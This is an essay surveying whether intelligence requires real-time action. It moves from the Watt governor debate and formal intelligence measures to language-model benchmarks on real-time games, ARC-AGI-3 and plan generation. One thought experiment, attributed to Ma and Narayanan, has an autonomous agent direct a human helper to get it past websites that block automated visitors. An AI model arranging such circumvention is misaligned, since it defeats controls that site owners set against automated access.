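The angle of the arms is an imperfect guide to the speed until they settle. On Bechtel's account, the angle can still represent the speed, because a representation can be wrong. A radiation detector that produced only false alarms would still represent radiation leaks, because its function is to signal them.

In a related paper, *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel addresses van Gelder's claim that the governor does not divide into parts with separate jobs. The reply in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* already suggests a division into three mechanisms. Steam pressure and the load determine the flywheel's speed, rotation determines the angle of the arms, and the linkage determines the opening of the valve. The three mechanisms work on different physical principles.

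Bechtel seems right about the governor, but this doesn't affect van Gelder's claim about timing. A representation can change continuously and influence other things while it changes. Bechtel thinks this is a useful new idea about the form representations can take.

### Planning for what is absent

The governor's arms represent a speed that is acting on them at that moment. But when a shopkeeper orders Christmas stock in September, December's customers have no effect on anything in the shop. The shopkeeper could react to every change in the shop within a second and still have nothing to sell in December.

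Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this objection in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They accepted that some behaviour needs no representation of the traditional kind, but said that the usual examples were too favourable. A robot that follows a wall always has the wall to guide it. Other problems, which they called "representation-hungry", involve things that are absent, distant or imaginary, or properties that take too many physical forms for a simple sensor to detect. For instance, someone carrying valuables out of a burning house has to recognise that a ring, a passport and an old letter are all valuable.

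Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, approached the same limit by asking which activities require concepts. Having a concept such as "red" requires being able to recognise what red things have in common, consider whether something else might be red, and combine the idea with others. Kirsh understood Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he was willing to accept much of this. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, may be visually difficult but require no reasoning, if the shapes and the picture so far are enough to show where each piece goes.

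But Kirsh lists many everyday activities that rely on concepts, such as taking advice, remembering a similar case, imagining what would happen, preparing for something and leaving oneself a reminder. He doubts that these are a small part of life and denies that they are always slow. A speaker chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds, and surely uses concepts to do it. Brooks had good reason to complain about the slow planners of his time, but their slowness may have been a fault of those programs.

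A defender of Brooks can partly answer this by pointing out that people often deal with absent things by making them present. If the shopkeeper writes "order Christmas stock" in the calendar for 10 September, he or she only has to read the calendar that day and react. In Kirsh's restatement, Brooks's robots already treat the world as an external memory. An agent made of simple reactions could follow much of a plan lasting months if the right notes appeared at the right times. But simple reactions don't explain where the plan came from, because whoever wrote the note had to think about December while it was still summer.

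The arguments for real-time action are strongest for walking, catching and regulating, where the relevant facts are present and change quickly, and weakest for long-term planning. Anyone who thinks a machine is intelligent only if it can both act in a changing world and pursue a goal for weeks will therefore need a separate argument for each requirement.

### Language models and time

Brooks wanted his machines to have bodies and to work in a changing world. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied that researchers could study complete agents in real environments without using robots. Operating systems and databases are real environments too. Other people create, move and delete files while the agent is working, and a command may fail or have an unexpected result. Experiments with software are also cheaper and require less specialised skill. Etzioni's group at the University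 of Washington was developing a "softbot", a software robot that used the Unix operating system. Its problems included planning with incomplete information and mixing planning with execution. Today's programming agents work in much the same kind of environment.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith are far more sceptical. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, argues that a machine with general human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. A computer can only run what someone can model mathematically, and they argue that nobody can model such systems well enough. Conversation is one of their main examples. What people want from a conversation changes as it goes on, and each remark alters the situation for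 the next, so past conversations are an unreliable guide to how a new one will go.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument resembles van Gelder's in treating the mind as a system that develops over time, but its conclusion is much stronger. That conclusion would follow only if a machine had to reproduce or predict such a system to match its abilities. The cart is a small counterexample to the general idea, since its controller corrects its position after every step without being able to predict the random slips of the wheels. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that a good reply to a grieving friend is harder to find than a correction of one centimetre, but that is only a reason to expect difficulty, and they claim impossibility. Language models have since become good enough at conversation to pass for people in a Turing test, in which judges try to tell by text who is human.

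A language model receives its input as a sequence, so it has information about order but not duration, unless someone supplies it. If a user replies after a month, the model gets the same text as it would after a minute. *Large Language Models Live in Time*, a forum post whose author calls it brainstorming, draws on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to list units of time that might be more natural for a model than hours and days, including the token, a step in a simulated environment, and a forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network. None of these has to advance in step with clock time, since training may pause and users may take as long as they like to answer. Carrigan, in *A few thoughts about the temporality of LLMs*, suggests that something like time passes for a model as the text of a conversation grows, but that it is certainly not clock time.

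This is very close to van Gelder's complaint that the steps of a computation have an order but no durations. For a model in a harness, the gap is partly practical, since the harness can add the date and time to each message. Even without timestamps, having no sense of elapsed time would be a weak reason to deny that a model is intelligent. A patient waking from an anaesthetic also has to ask how long the operation took, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

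The mathematician David Mumford writes about a different kind of time, the years a person takes to learn to act among other people. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), he argues that human agency takes about 20 years to develop. At four or five, children begin to understand that others have minds of their own and to remember sequences of events in their own lives. They can then play together and look forward to things, but they can't yet make plans that contain smaller plans, or plans with alternatives that depend on how an earlier step turns out. These abilities mature in adolescence. As they develop, so does the brain's myelin, the insulation that long nerve connections need to work properly, which builds up rapidly in the first five years and again in adolescence.

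Language models have skipped all this. Mumford points out that they have no senses, and that their training texts describe countless alternative worlds as well as the real one. People learn how to behave at work from experience, mistakes and other people's reactions, and he thinks an AI office assistant would likewise have to start as an apprentice. It would have to get to know its colleagues and remember its whole history with them, "especially its mistakes". He proposes a system with one central language model and many separate agents, each learning its own job in its own surroundings. He names it after Shesha, the many-headed serpent of Hindu mythology.

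Mumford's case is about memory and learning, and would hold even for an assistant that answered its colleagues only once a day. Such an assistant would plausibly do better with a history. The claim that it needs something like a human apprenticeship is less secure, because the evidence comes from how children develop, and a machine might learn the same things differently. Mumford considers training on novels, since they simulate social life in a way, but leaves open whether this would work. An example in Brooks's history of the field suggests caution about inferring what machines need from how humans learn. In the late 1940s, Alan Turing thought that learning languages would depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible for a machine, but language models have since learned to write fluently without either.

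Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, instead count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes, and learns from experience. Language models can predict from the statistics of text alone. For the other three, Ma and Narayanan say, the agent's symbols need a link to something outside them. A goal requires some states of the world to count as better than others. To understand causes, an agent has to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs results that show which actions were good. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this.

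In one thought experiment, an agent on a server can write files, make its own tools and use the internet. Its task is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It looks for work it can sell, such as repairing code, compares what each method earns, and does more of what pays. A human helper transfers money and gets the agent past websites that block automated visitors, but only on the agent's instructions, and all the ideas have to come from the agent.

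If one accepts Ma and Narayanan's definition, this is a good argument that a body is unnecessary, but it is less informative about time. They build continuous interaction into their definition of an agent, so they never ask whether something could be intelligent without it. They also assume that the agent has practically unlimited computing power at no cost, which removes much of the pressure that real time puts on a real agent. Their example does require results to come back before the deadline, in time to change what the agent does next. For selling code repairs, a delay of a few hours would usually be harmless.

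### A thermostat and a person who works by letter

Acting in real time doesn't seem to be enough for intelligence. A thermostat responds to a room's temperature as it changes, yet hardly anyone would call it intelligent, and van Gelder doesn't claim that Watt's governor thinks. Brooks could reply that he was talking about complete robots with many behaviours. His robot Allen does seem a little more intelligent than a thermostat, since it can explore a room and get out of people's way. But both act in real time, so the difference seems to come from Allen's wider range of behaviours.

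A thought experiment can test whether acting in real time is necessary for intelligence. A woman owns a vineyard and runs it entirely by letter from another country. A letter takes four days each way, so she can't respond to anything in less than eight days. She can still decide which vines to replace, whom to hire and when to borrow money, and she can change her mind when the accounts arrive. She can do nothing if frost threatens tonight, but in January she can write to her manager, "If the forecast for any night in April is below zero, light the heaters." The manager can then apply her policy in real time.

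Moving abroad did not make her less intelligent, but she can no longer do tasks in which the situation changes faster than her letters travel, such as running a fire brigade. Her intelligence therefore doesn't depend on acting in real time, although some tasks that take intelligence do. The slower the agent is, the more such tasks there are.

She is still a human being with a body, however, and she spent decades dealing with people face to face before she wrote her first letter. Her example shows that one can use intelligence without acting in real time, but she may have needed real-time experience to acquire it. Mumford's argument about childhood suggests that people do need such experience.

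A language model could settle whether a machine, like a person, needs to grow up among people to be intelligent. Suppose a model took over the vineyard's correspondence and, over several years, made decisions as good as the owner's. Calling only the owner intelligent, because only she had grown up among other people, would make intelligence depend on the model's past. No test of what the model can do, in real time or by letter, would then count for or against its intelligence.

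## Measures of intelligence that count thinking time

One well-known measure of intelligence would not penalize the owner who runs her vineyard by letter for being slow. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to define intelligence for any agent, human or machine, in a single equation. They started from experts' informal definitions, distilled them into a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of that idea mathematically.

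### A measure that allows unlimited thinking

In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the environment sends the next observation and reward. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit description.

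The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because it does well in one complex environment and badly in almost all the others. A far simpler program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

The measure covers several abilities needed to act over time. The agent doesn't know its environment beforehand, so it has to learn from feedback as it acts. It also has to plan. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down on the next turn for a much larger reward.

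However, the score doesn't depend on speed. The agent chooses each action from a history of observations, rewards and actions that doesn't include times, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second per action and the other takes a million years. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its history and every possible future, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent designed according to this measure "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

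Legg and Hutter consider efficiency important but exclude it from the definition of intelligence. They criticise a rival proposal for using only problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, arguing that agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough let them solve harder problems as well. They also distinguish a definition from a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularities, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

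### A careful agent and a hasty one

A small example shows what changes when the environment doesn't wait for an agent to think. The environment asks yes-or-no questions and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing earns zero on average. A careful agent takes 10 seconds per question and is right 95% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 per question. A hasty agent takes one second per question, is right 70% of the time and earns an average of 0.4.

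If the environment waits for each answer, the careful agent wins by 0.9 to 0.4. If the same agents face questions that disappear after four seconds, and an unanswered question earns nothing, the careful agent is still thinking when each question disappears. It earns zero, and the hasty agent wins with 0.4.

### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) question whether a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They add that ignoring thinking time makes building an intelligent machine look easier than it is, because an exhaustive search through all the possibilities would be enough. They therefore designed a test that takes the agent's speed into account.

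The obvious ways to count thinking time have loopholes. Suppose the examiner adds up the rewards that an agent collects in one minute, with each new question appearing as soon as the agent has answered the last. A hasty agent answers 60 questions and collects 24 points on average, while a careful one answers six and collects 5.4. An agent only slightly better than chance could beat both if it answered fast enough. Averaging the rewards over the questions answered removes this advantage, but then an agent can answer one question at random and, if it is lucky, stop with a perfect average.

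Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's solution is an average that shrinks the record of an agent that stops:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ*) / n*, where n* = n · t/τ, rounded down

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order, n is the number of actions the agent has completed, t is the time when it completed the last one, and τ is the time allowed. Suppose an agent answers ten questions correctly in ten seconds and then stops. If τ is 20 seconds, n* is 5 and only the first five answers count. If τ is 100 seconds, only the first answer counts. If τ is more than 100 seconds, no answers count and the score is zero.

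The test begins with a very simple environment and a tiny time limit, such as a microsecond. When the time is up, the examiner records the average v and moves the agent to a new environment. The new environment is more complex if v was positive and simpler if v was negative, and the time limit grows by half. The final score is the mean of all the averages. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop at any point and still have an estimate.

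Under these rules, the hasty agent scores nothing in the first 36 environments and the careful agent scores nothing in the first 42, because those environments end too soon. If both keep their accuracy as the questions become more complex, the hasty agent leads by 0.06 to 0 after 42 environments, which take about 50 seconds. The careful agent overtakes it after about six minutes and leads by 0.17 to 0.12 after 48 minutes, so speed matters less in longer tests.

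An agent can run out of time in the test, but each environment stays the same until the agent acts, like the questions in a written exam. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered giving every action a fixed time slot instead, but found it hard to choose a length that would suit very different agents. A slot long enough for a slow agent would make a fast one wait.

### An agent that its environment computes

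Orseau and Ring went further than the earlier measures by having the environment itself carry out the agent's computations. In the earlier measures, the agent's thinking happens outside the world, as if on a separate computer that nothing in the world can slow down or damage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's 1995 definition of bounded optimality had already limited that computer, but kept it separate. It runs the agent's program for a fixed time at each step, perhaps 0.01 seconds, and uses a default action if none is ready.

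They call the result space-time embedded intelligence. The value of an agent is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

In this equation, πₜ is the agent's complete state at step t, including its program and memory. The sum runs over all possible next states, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces each one, given everything that has happened so far. The function u assigns a value between 0 and 1 to the history, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The final V is the value of everything after that step. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among all programs of at most l̃ bits, where l̃ is the length of the longest program its programmers are willing to write.

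The equation has no time limit and doesn't need one, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets and keeps changing while the agent computes. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off together according to fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and u is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one that starts 25 cells away arrives after 100 steps. If the agent's cells need 150 steps to work out a defence, the agent dies before they finish.

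Of the three measures, this is the only one in which the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. It is also the furthest from a usable test, because calculating a score requires ρ, which for a real agent means a model of the universe. Orseau and Ring say they "greatly lack insight" into it.

### Who sets the pace?

One objection to counting time is that the result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the agent's intelligence. In the example of the yes-or-no questions, the hasty agent wins with a limit of four seconds per question, but the careful agent wins with a limit of 12. The careful agent also wins at four seconds if it runs on a computer three times as fast, because it then needs only 3.3 seconds. It seems odd that an agent could become more intelligent than its rival just by running on a faster computer.

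Real tasks have time limits. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, however fast its driver thinks. A program that needs ten seconds to recognise a pedestrian can't drive the car, but it might be able to on a faster computer. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the computer that runs the agent is part of the environment, and a good agent might even improve that computer.

This reply works for particular tasks but is less convincing for a general score, because someone still has to decide how many of the tasks should be fast. As Schneider and colleagues observe, an environment that waits suits coding and most computer use, where little changes unless the agent acts. Replacing such tasks with driving and ball games would shift the advantage from careful agents to hasty ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer the practical solution of testing an agent twice, first with a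 limit on time and then with a limit on the number of actions. Two agents that behave identically at different speeds get the same score on the second test, so comparing an agent's two results shows how much speed affects its score.

### Games that don't wait for language models

Language models face the choice between care and haste all the time, because they reason by producing text. A model that thinks longer often gives a better answer, but a later one. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to measure the effect. It contains three simple video games:

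- In Freeway, the agent crosses a road with moving cars.
- In Snake, it steers a growing snake toward apples that soon vanish.
- In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner that acts independently.

As in Tileworld, the game continues while the agent thinks. It advances one step each time the agent produces a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game uses a default one, such as moving straight ahead. Wen and colleagues could change the time pressure and the difficulty of the games separately.

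The study compared three kinds of agent, all built from models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reactive agent used V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, and chose a new action at every step. The planning agent used R1, a model trained to reason at length, and produced a series of actions, no matter how many steps the game advanced while it was reasoning. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models in parallel. R1 planned without interruption, while V3 looked at the latest state of the game, read R1's unfinished reasoning and chose an action before the step ended.

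As the games became harder, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is the highest result observed. As the time pressure increased, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. AgileThinker's score fell only to 0.50 in the harder games and to 0.58 under greater time pressure. In one game of Snake, the reactive agent moved toward the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent predicted the trap, but was still planning from a position that the snake had already left.

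Cutting the planner's reasoning short did not help. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 at the token limit, it often produced no usable action, and in one condition it scored 0.01 against V3's 0.39. In Freeway, R1 did better when it wrote a short program to choose its actions than when it listed the actions directly. It did worse with a program in the other two games, probably because a good strategy was too complicated to write as one.

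AgileThinker uses a fast model and a slow one, in a division of work similar to the Remote Agent's. Brooks expected little from this kind of arrangement, but it worked very well in these games, probably in part because the fast model could read the slow one's unfinished reasoning.

Counting tokens makes the results independent of hardware, which partly answers the objection about pace. Wen and colleagues also ran the games on wall-clock time, with one step every six minutes, about as long as DeepSeek's service took to produce 8,000 tokens.

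| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker won every game here too. The snake in Snake moved only once every six minutes, which would give a person plenty of time to study the board and choose a move. The planning agent still scored near zero because R1 took so long to reach its decisions. The experiment is better evidence about how to build an agent than about how fast today's models are. The models it tested are now old, and Wen and colleagues warn against using the test to compare different models, since each divides text into tokens differently.

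A newer benchmark, *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), has 100 small visual games that researchers can run in real time, slow down or pause. This shows whether an agent fails because it doesn't understand a game or because it understands it too late. The benchmark revealed large gaps in what agents could do in real time. When allowed to write code, the most powerful agents wrote programs that removed the need to watch the game and react to it.

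The vineyard owner's instruction about the heaters worked the same way. Whether writing a program counts as passing depends on the purpose of the test. An agent that writes one has dealt with the game's pace, which is enough for many practical jobs. But it hasn't shown that it can handle a fast situation when it has no time to write a program.

### How much time has passed?

An agent can also fail by misjudging how long ago something happened. Suppose a user asks for a share price, leaves and comes back with another question about it. The agent can reuse the price it looked up if only ten seconds have passed, but it should check again after an hour.

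*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested whether models make this judgment as people do. The researchers showed people conversations with different time gaps between messages, asked whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly, and compared their preferences with the models' decisions. Agents sometimes relied on outdated information and sometimes repeated searches for information that was still current. Even with timestamps on the messages, no model scored above 65% on a normalised scale of agreement with people.

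Besides a timestamp, the model therefore has to account for how quickly each kind of information goes out of date when deciding what to do. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little. Additional training on this judgment worked better, which suggests that the weakness comes from a gap in training and could be temporary. The study dates from October 2025, so its 65% figure is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

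### ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) takes the opposite approach and tests interaction with turn-based games, in which nothing changes between the player's actions. The foundation chose this format because it wanted to test reasoning rather than perception and reflexes. The games are unfamiliar puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to do it.

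The score measures efficiency, but only in actions. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the number taken by the median person who completed the level. If the person needed 10 actions and the agent 20, the agent gets 25%. If the agent needed 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count more than earlier ones, and the total can't exceed 100%. Reasoning steps and tool calls inside the model don't count as actions. The foundation acknowledges that time and computing are also resources, but chose actions as a single measure that allows a fair comparison between people and machines. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, thinking is free.

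At launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, although people with no training could solve all the games. By November, the best models had essentially solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Many smaller or cheaper models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82% in October.

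The harness contributed substantially to this rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar difference for the next generation. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests.

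GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness. The fair comparison is with 62.7%, an eightfold improvement in less than two months, though news reports often used the 99.9% instead. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in a compact logical shorthand and used them to plan, so it was learning while it acted, at least for the length of a game.

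TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the better harness and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. In these games, what the model could carry forward from earlier turns seems to have mattered more than how long it thought before each move. When both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the better one was also about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens, though the benchmark's score doesn't include speed or token use.

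## A whole plan written in one answer

A model that writes a complete plan in one answer reads a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal, then returns a full list of actions. It chooses each action without seeing the results of earlier ones, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

Each action changes what is possible afterwards, so the model has to predict the situation after every step. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, can try a sequence of actions in that text, find that the sixth step is impossible and start again. But it checks the plan only against its own predictions. It cannot find out if the description it was given is wrong, or if something unexpected happens when someone carries out the plan.

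### Stacking blocks

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes Blocksworld, a traditional puzzle about rearranging blocks on a table. The rules have the same form as those of Shakey's planner. The player has one hand, which can hold one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another one, put a block down on the table, or stack it on another block. A block must have nothing on top of it before the hand can take it or stack another block on it.

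*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example with four blocks. A blue block is on top of an orange one, and a red block and a yellow block stand separately beside them. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue one. The hand can't pick up the orange block while the blue one is on it, so the shortest plan has four steps. The table shows this plan and the solution to the same puzzle in a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld.

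| Step | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
| 2 | Put down the blue block | Succumb object b |
| 3 | Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
| 4 | Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

In the disguised version, "harmony" means that the hand is empty, and "object b craves object c" means that block b is on block c. The model gets all the rules in these code words, including the rule that attacking an object requires harmony. Because the logic is unchanged, the new names make no difference to a conventional planning program. A model that solves only the ordinary version is probably relying on familiar phrases about blocks rather than working out what each action does.

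### From five blocks to 477

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested three early language models, two versions of GPT-3 and BLOOM, on small puzzles that had at most five blocks and mostly took no more than eight steps. All three did poorly. In a preliminary comparison, people scored 70% at finding the shortest plan.

By September 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without special training in reasoning, could solve 62.6% of 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. No model of this kind solved even 5% of the disguised puzzles. Explaining the code words in the prompt hardly helped, and GPT-4 still solved only 10%. Valmeekam and colleagues took this to suggest that the models were retrieving something similar to what they had seen in training.

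That month OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When random strings of letters and digits replaced the code words, it still solved 37.3%. It solved only 23.63% of longer puzzles, which needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, such as having two blocks each on top of the other, it recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote out a full plan anyway in 54%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 ordinary puzzles in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per puzzle.

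In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder tests, and they later tested models from 2026 as well. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205, one of them with a plan of 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planner, which solved 234 within a limit of 30 minutes per task.

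Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks when all the names were replaced with random strings. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle anyway, so it may have benefited from similar puzzles in its training. But in the four kinds of task that it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer in total than with the original names.

The models did best on tasks where the same pattern of actions repeats. In the block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. Following this short rule produces a very long plan, so a plan's length is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

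Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding one that works. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) asked models for the shortest solution in a single answer. Every answer from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 was legal and solved the puzzle, but their plans averaged 8 to 13 moves more than the shortest solution. Spatial puzzles also remain difficult. In *MindTopo* (2026), Astra solved 81.87% of the easy planning tasks, compared with 99.87% for people, and 17.73% of the hard ones.

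These uneven results may arise because planning involves two abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed models' answers to 1,040 questions about planning problems in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Some questions were about whether an action was possible and what it would change. Others were about which situations could be reached through some sequence of actions, and what had to happen on the way to the goal. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single actions but barely improved answers to the wider questions, and strength in one ability did not make up for weakness in the other. However, the study covered only models with up to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones that solved the hardest block puzzles.

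### Planning a trip

In the block puzzles, the model gets every relevant fact at the start. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find the facts themselves. An agent planned a trip of several days down to the minute, or filled a shopping cart as cheaply as possible. It could make up to 400 tool calls to search databases of flights, hotels or products. Some facts were easy to miss, such as an attraction being closed on the planned day, or a more expensive product qualifying for a coupon that made the whole cart cheaper. The agent got feedback while collecting information, but none on the finished plan, which nobody carried out.

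A single mistake can ruin such a plan. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 88.5% of eight groups of common-sense checks, such as those on opening hours and costs, and met all of the user's personal wishes in 83.3% of the trips. But only 35.0% of its trips were right in every respect. This is close to the roughly 31% (0.885⁸ × 0.833) expected if the mistakes were independent.

Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard of March 2026 shows that mistakes are not always independent. Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly lower averages than GPT-5.2 on both kinds of check, but 61.5% of its trips were completely right, compared with the 24% predicted by the same calculation. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer trips. Opus 4.6 led the leaderboard with 58.9% across travel and shopping, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 48.2%. The best models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so these scores probably understate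 what AI can now do.

### Is a full plan too big?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that reality is too large and chaotic to plan for fully in advance. In his example, a biology researcher's next step depends on how the last experiment turned out, so a complete plan would need a branch for every possible result, then more branches for every result after that. Soares makes this point as part of a separate argument about whether capable AI systems will want things.

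Suppose the researcher does one experiment a day for 28 days, and each has two possible outcomes. There are then 2²⁸ possible histories, or about 268 million. A researcher who waits for each result has to make only 28 decisions, but a plan with a separate instruction for every day on every branch needs about 268 million instructions. At 20 tokens each, they would fill a million-token context window more than 5,000 times. With three possible outcomes a day, there would be almost 23 trillion histories.

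Most branches don't need their own instructions. If the right experiment depends only on the day and on how many experiments have succeeded so far, the plan has to cover just 406 situations. A policy can be shorter still. Ten blocks can stand on a table in almost 59 million arrangements, but "put every block on the table, then build the stacks from the bottom up" works for all of them. A model can also write a program that reads each result and chooses the next action, so the action is closed-loop even though the model writes only one answer.

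Whether a full plan is possible therefore depends less on the number of branches than on whether they are similar enough for a short rule to cover them. In Blocksworld they are, because four kinds of action account for everything that can happen. A laboratory is less predictable. A policy might include the rule "if the cells die, repeat the experiment with half the dose", but if the cells are dying because the incubator is broken, a researcher following that rule will keep halving the dose until someone checks the temperature.

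The policy could include the instruction "if anything seems odd, ask the model again". This is sensible, but the plan is then no longer made entirely in advance. Soares's argument is about plans that do not contain the planner, and this one needs the planner whenever its rules don't cover a situation.

Searching a database may be enough to find out that a museum is closed, but in a long project the relevant fact may not exist until part of the work is done. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asked models to choose between options in long tasks where the better choice became clear only later. The models were less accurate when the answer depended on more of the later work. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. The models reasoned longest about the hardest choices, which suggests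 that they recognised the difficulty but lacked the evidence to resolve it.

An incomplete plan can be useful to an agent that then acts step by step. In *DCAS* (2026), a small programming model solved 42.8% of its tasks without a plan, 48.2% when it first wrote its own, and 57.8% when the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one for it. Part of the last gain presumably came from Sonnet's better understanding of the problem. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), however, a list of subtasks written in advance did not improve a model's control of a robot and slowed the work. One reason could be that a program's files change only when the agent edits them, whereas objects shift whenever a robot touches them.

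### Carrying out a plan

An agent with a perfect plan can still make mistakes carrying it out. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never recovers from an error, then it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps when p = 0.99.

| Success per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 90% chance of success |
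|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that language models which write one token after another are "doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny in a test of single steps, but it makes the agent's longest tasks ten times as long. These lengths are counted in steps, so they don't translate directly into METR's time horizon. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the time horizon measures whole tasks in human working time.

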